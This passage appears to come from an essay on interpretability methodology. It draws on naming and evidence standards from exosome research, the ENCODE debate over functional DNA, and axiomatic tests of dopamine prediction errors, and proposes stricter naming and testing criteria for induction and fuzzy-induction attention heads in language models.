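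In practice, researchers often identified exosomes by size. *Exosomes and Small Extracellular Vesicles as an Alternative* (2026) describes the older classification, which put exosomes below 150 nanometres and the vesicles that bud from the membrane between 100 and 1,000. A vesicle of 120 nanometres could be either, and current isolation methods can't reliably separate vesicles by origin. The name "exosome" came to cover small vesicles in general. In many studies of scars, for example, researchers used it for vesicles they had identified only by size or by a simple precipitation method, according to *Extracellular vesicle-mediated cell–cell communication in keloids and hypertrophic scars* (2026).

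The problem matters for medicine because researchers hope to use vesicles in diagnosis and treatment. Vesicles carry material that can reflect the state of the cell they came from and can change other cells. But *Minimal Information for Studies of Extracellular Vesicles (MISEV)*, a review of ten years of guidelines, points out that most preparations also contain non-vesicle particles such as lipoproteins. An effect that a study credits to exosomes could therefore come from something else in the sample.

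The International Society for Extracellular Vesicles published guidelines for studying these vesicles in 2014, 2018 and 2023. *Minimal information for studies of extracellular vesicles (MISEV2023)* lists naming among the problems that hold the field back. It recommends the neutral term "extracellular vesicle" (EV) and discourages "exosome" unless a study has demonstrated the vesicle's origin. Researchers can add what they measured, for example by writing "small extracellular vesicles", usually meaning those under 200 nanometres, and stating how they separated them. *Emerging role of extracellular vesicles in the respiratory system* gives other examples, such as "CD9-positive EVs", which carry the protein CD9, and "lung epithelial cell-derived EVs".

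A head that scores highly on random tokens could likewise have a name that implies nothing about its mechanism. A study might refer to "repeat-matching heads (prefix matching above 0.3 on 50 random tokens, repeated once)", and to "repeat-copying heads" if they also pass the copying test. It would reserve "induction head" for a head that demonstrably uses the output of an earlier previous-token head. In these terms, the 2022 hypothesis about large models becomes two claims:

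1. Repeat-copying heads perform most in-context learning.
2. They do so by much the same mechanism as the induction heads in small models.

Either claim could be true without the other, which is easy to miss when both use the same name.

The vesicle guidelines also avoid the main drawback of Bridgman's rule, that every measurement would get its own concept. They keep one broad noun and add qualifiers, so readers can still compare studies that used different methods.

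Most vesicles will probably always keep the neutral name, because it is rarely practical to show where a vesicle came from. But a head's mechanism remains in the weights, where researchers can test it. They can replace the output of the previous-token heads and check whether the later head still finds its match, which could show that a repeat-matching head qualifies for the stricter name.

But that check is less clear-cut than checking where a vesicle formed. A vesicle either formed inside the compartment or didn't, whereas a head can depend on the two-head circuit to any degree. In Redwood Research's two-layer model, the standard mechanism recovered only 35% of the induction heads' effect. Anyone who reserves the name for mechanistic induction heads would still need to choose a cut-off, and few heads might meet a strict one.

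Guidelines don't change habits quickly either. Twelve years after the first version, reviews still warn against using "exosome" loosely. The neutral term, "extracellular vesicle", has also widened. The 2023 guidelines dropped "naturally" from its definition to avoid excluding engineered vesicles. That change is harmless because the society made it openly and gave a reason.

### Functional DNA: keeping kinds of evidence apart

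An American research institute launched the ENCODE project in 2003 to find every functional element in the human genome. *A User's Guide to the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE)* (2011) referred to "candidate" functional elements. *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) reported biochemical functions for 80% of the genome.

That figure depended on an unusually broad definition. A stretch of DNA counted as functional if it encoded a product, such as a protein, or if it showed a reproducible biochemical signature, such as a protein binding to it. One such event in one type of cell was enough. The following figures, from the 2012 paper and a later one by members of the project, show how much the definition matters:

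| What a stretch of DNA must do to count | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Encode protein | 1.5% |
| Bind one of the proteins that the project mapped | 8.1% |
| Carry chemical marks typical of the switches that control genes | About 20% |
| Be copied into RNA | More than 75% |
| Take part in any of the biochemical events measured | 80.4% |

Most of the 80% comes from the loosest criterion, since cells copy a lot of DNA into RNA that may have no use. The ENCODE Project Consortium also cited estimates that natural selection preserves only 3–8% of the genome.

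Dan Graur and colleagues replied fiercely in a 2013 paper, "On the Immortality of Television Sets", arguing that the consortium had confused two meanings of "function". The selected-effect function of a part is the effect for which natural selection preserved it, while its causal role is anything it does. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but animals have hearts because they pump blood. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* compares the confusion to saying, after a road accident, that the function of a car's hood is to injure pedestrians. Graur and colleagues added that if 80% of the genome is functional but selection preserves less than 10%, at least 70% must have functions that no mutation can damage.

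Mattick and Dinger (2013) defended the consortium in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, arguing that the low estimates were circular. To decide whether selection has preserved a sequence, biologists compare it with DNA that they assume has no function, often the remains of sequences that once copied themselves around the genome. If some of that DNA does have a function, the estimates are too low. The objection is reasonable, and estimates that use other baselines are higher, at roughly 12–15%, but still far below 80%.

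In 2014, members of the project published a response. Kellis, Wold and colleagues (2014), in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome*, accepted that biology has no universal definition of function and separated the evidence into three kinds. Each has a rough counterpart for attention heads:

| Evidence | What it shows | Main weakness | Counterpart for heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemical | Something happens at this stretch of DNA | It may be a side effect | Prefix-matching and copying scores |
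| Genetic | Changing the DNA changes the organism | Other DNA may compensate | Ablation |
| Evolutionary | Natural selection has preserved the DNA | It misses recent functions and doesn't reveal a mechanism | Whether training favours the head, and for what |

Kellis and colleagues give examples of each weakness. The protein GATA1 has to bind to certain switches for them to work, but it also binds to many sites where it has no detectable effect. Conversely, deleting large stretches of DNA that has changed little during evolution sometimes makes no visible difference to the animal. They conclude that biochemical signatures alone can't prove function. By 2020, *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* defined functional elements more narrowly, as those that specify a product or have biochemical activities with "mechanistic roles" in regulation.

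Olsson and colleagues also graded their evidence, but only by the strongest argument for each claim. Keeping the kinds of evidence apart would show where they disagree. For example, a head might match repeated tokens almost perfectly and make no difference when removed. Researchers would then need to explain why. Perhaps other heads compensate, or the matching has no effect on the output. *Genomic indicators of gene function* (2026) explains that genome researchers now often start from the hypothesis that a sequence has no function. Under a comparable rule for heads, a high score on random tokens would only make a head a candidate.

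Models have their greatest advantage over organisms in the evolutionary row, because researchers can rerun a model's training without a particular incentive but can't rerun human evolution without a particular selection pressure. The HAPAX experiments removed the reward for copying repeated pairs, and few strong induction heads formed. In Graur's terms, this suggests that the selected-effect function of induction heads is literal copying.

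That finding doesn't limit what the heads do later. Cook and colleagues mention a region of the human brain that is important for reading, although writing is too recent for natural selection to have shaped the region for it. Similarly, induction heads could form because copying lowers the loss and later support other abilities. Ablating the heads in the trained model can test for this, and evidence from training can't replace that test.

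### Dopamine: testing every version of a hypothesis at once

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Learning theorists write it as

prediction error = λ − ΣV

Here λ is the strength of the association between a reward and a signal that fully predicts it, and ΣV is the combined strength of the associations for all the signals present. According to an influential hypothesis, dopamine neurons signal this error. They should fire more after an unexpected reward, less when an expected reward does not arrive, and at their normal rate when everything goes as expected. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* calls this hypothesis fundamental to neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make economic decisions.

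The hypothesis has many versions, because researchers have to decide how to measure reward and what to assume about how animals form expectations. Researchers usually choose one learning model, calculate its prediction errors and look for brain activity that correlates with them. *Policy Adjustment in a Dynamic Economic Game* did this with two models of how people choose, and the errors from both correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives dopamine. Such a correlation doesn't show which version is right, and it could also arise if the region responds to anything striking, whether good or bad. If researchers find no correlation, they may just have chosen the wrong model.

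In 2008, the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean proposed a different kind of test. They worked out conditions, or axioms, that brain activity must meet under *every* version of the hypothesis. For a gamble that a person can either win or lose, the conditions are roughly these:

1. If winning produces a stronger response than losing at some odds, it must do so at all odds.
2. If changing the odds weakens the response to winning, it must also weaken the response to losing.
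3. Outcomes that the person fully expected must all produce the same response.

To see how the conditions work, count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The table compares a true prediction error with a signal of mere surprise, which is 1 minus the probability of whatever happened:

| Chance of winning | Prediction error after a win | Prediction error after a loss | Surprise after a win | Surprise after a loss |
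|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The prediction error meets the first two conditions, because it is always higher after a win than after a loss, and better odds of winning lower it after both outcomes. The surprise signal fails the first condition because it is higher after a win when the chance of winning is 25%, but higher after a loss when the chance is 75%. It fails the second because better odds lower it after a win and raise it after a loss. Both signals are zero when the outcome is certain, so both meet the third condition.

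Robb Rutledge applied the test to brain scans in 2010 with Dean, Caplin and the neuroscientist Paul Glimcher. Activity in the striatum and several other regions met the conditions, but activity in the anterior insula did not. No model of reward prediction error can therefore explain the insula activity, whatever the model's assumptions about reward or learning. The researchers suggested that this region responds to how striking an outcome is. In *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* (2012), Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues applied the same criteria to the brain's magnetic fields to find out when the signal appears after a gamble.

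This approach suits fuzzy induction particularly well. The main difficulty there is that nobody has specified how to measure similarity, just as nobody had to specify how to measure reward in order to use the axioms. Suppose that similarity can be anything at all, provided that it depends only on the two tokens compared. Take a prompt that contains some word X directly before a word B and later ends with A. A fuzzy induction head's attention score from A to B, before the softmax, should then meet conditions such as these:

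1. If one choice of X gives B a higher score than another choice does, it should do so for every B and at every place in the prompt.
2. No choice of X should give B a higher score than A itself does, and some choices should give it a lower one.
3. When B receives more attention, the head should raise the logit of B, or of a word similar to B, by more.

The head that always attends to the previous position fails the second condition, because its score for B is the same whatever X is. A head that responds to familiar phrases fails the first condition. It might score "potato" higher after "hot" than after "guard", and "rail" higher after "guard" than after "hot". No measure of how similar "hot" and "guard" are to the final word could produce both results. The conditions therefore exclude some heads under every permitted measure of similarity, which the open-ended definition of fuzzy induction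 can't do.

A defender could object that a large model's representation of a word depends on context, so "bank" may resemble "river" in one prompt and "money" in another. Researchers can reduce this problem by filling the rest of the prompt with unrelated words. If the defender instead allows similarity to depend on everything in the prompt, the claim again fits every head.

The conditions would be easier to test in a model than in a brain. Brain scans are noisy, so an apparent violation may be a measurement error. A model's attention scores barely change when it rereads the same prompt, so researchers can trust a clear reversal. They would still need to decide in advance how large a reversal must be to count as a violation, since even a good fuzzy induction head may rank two almost equally similar words inconsistently.

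The conditions for fuzzy induction are also weaker than Caplin and Dean's in one respect, because they can rule out a head but can't prove that it does induction. For gambles with two outcomes, any activity that meets all three of Caplin and Dean's conditions can be described as a reward prediction error. Neither set of conditions can establish what a signal is for. A brain region may carry a perfect prediction error that nothing uses for learning, and a head may match similar words perfectly without contributing to in-context learning. Researchers would therefore still have to remove the heads that pass and measure what the model loses.
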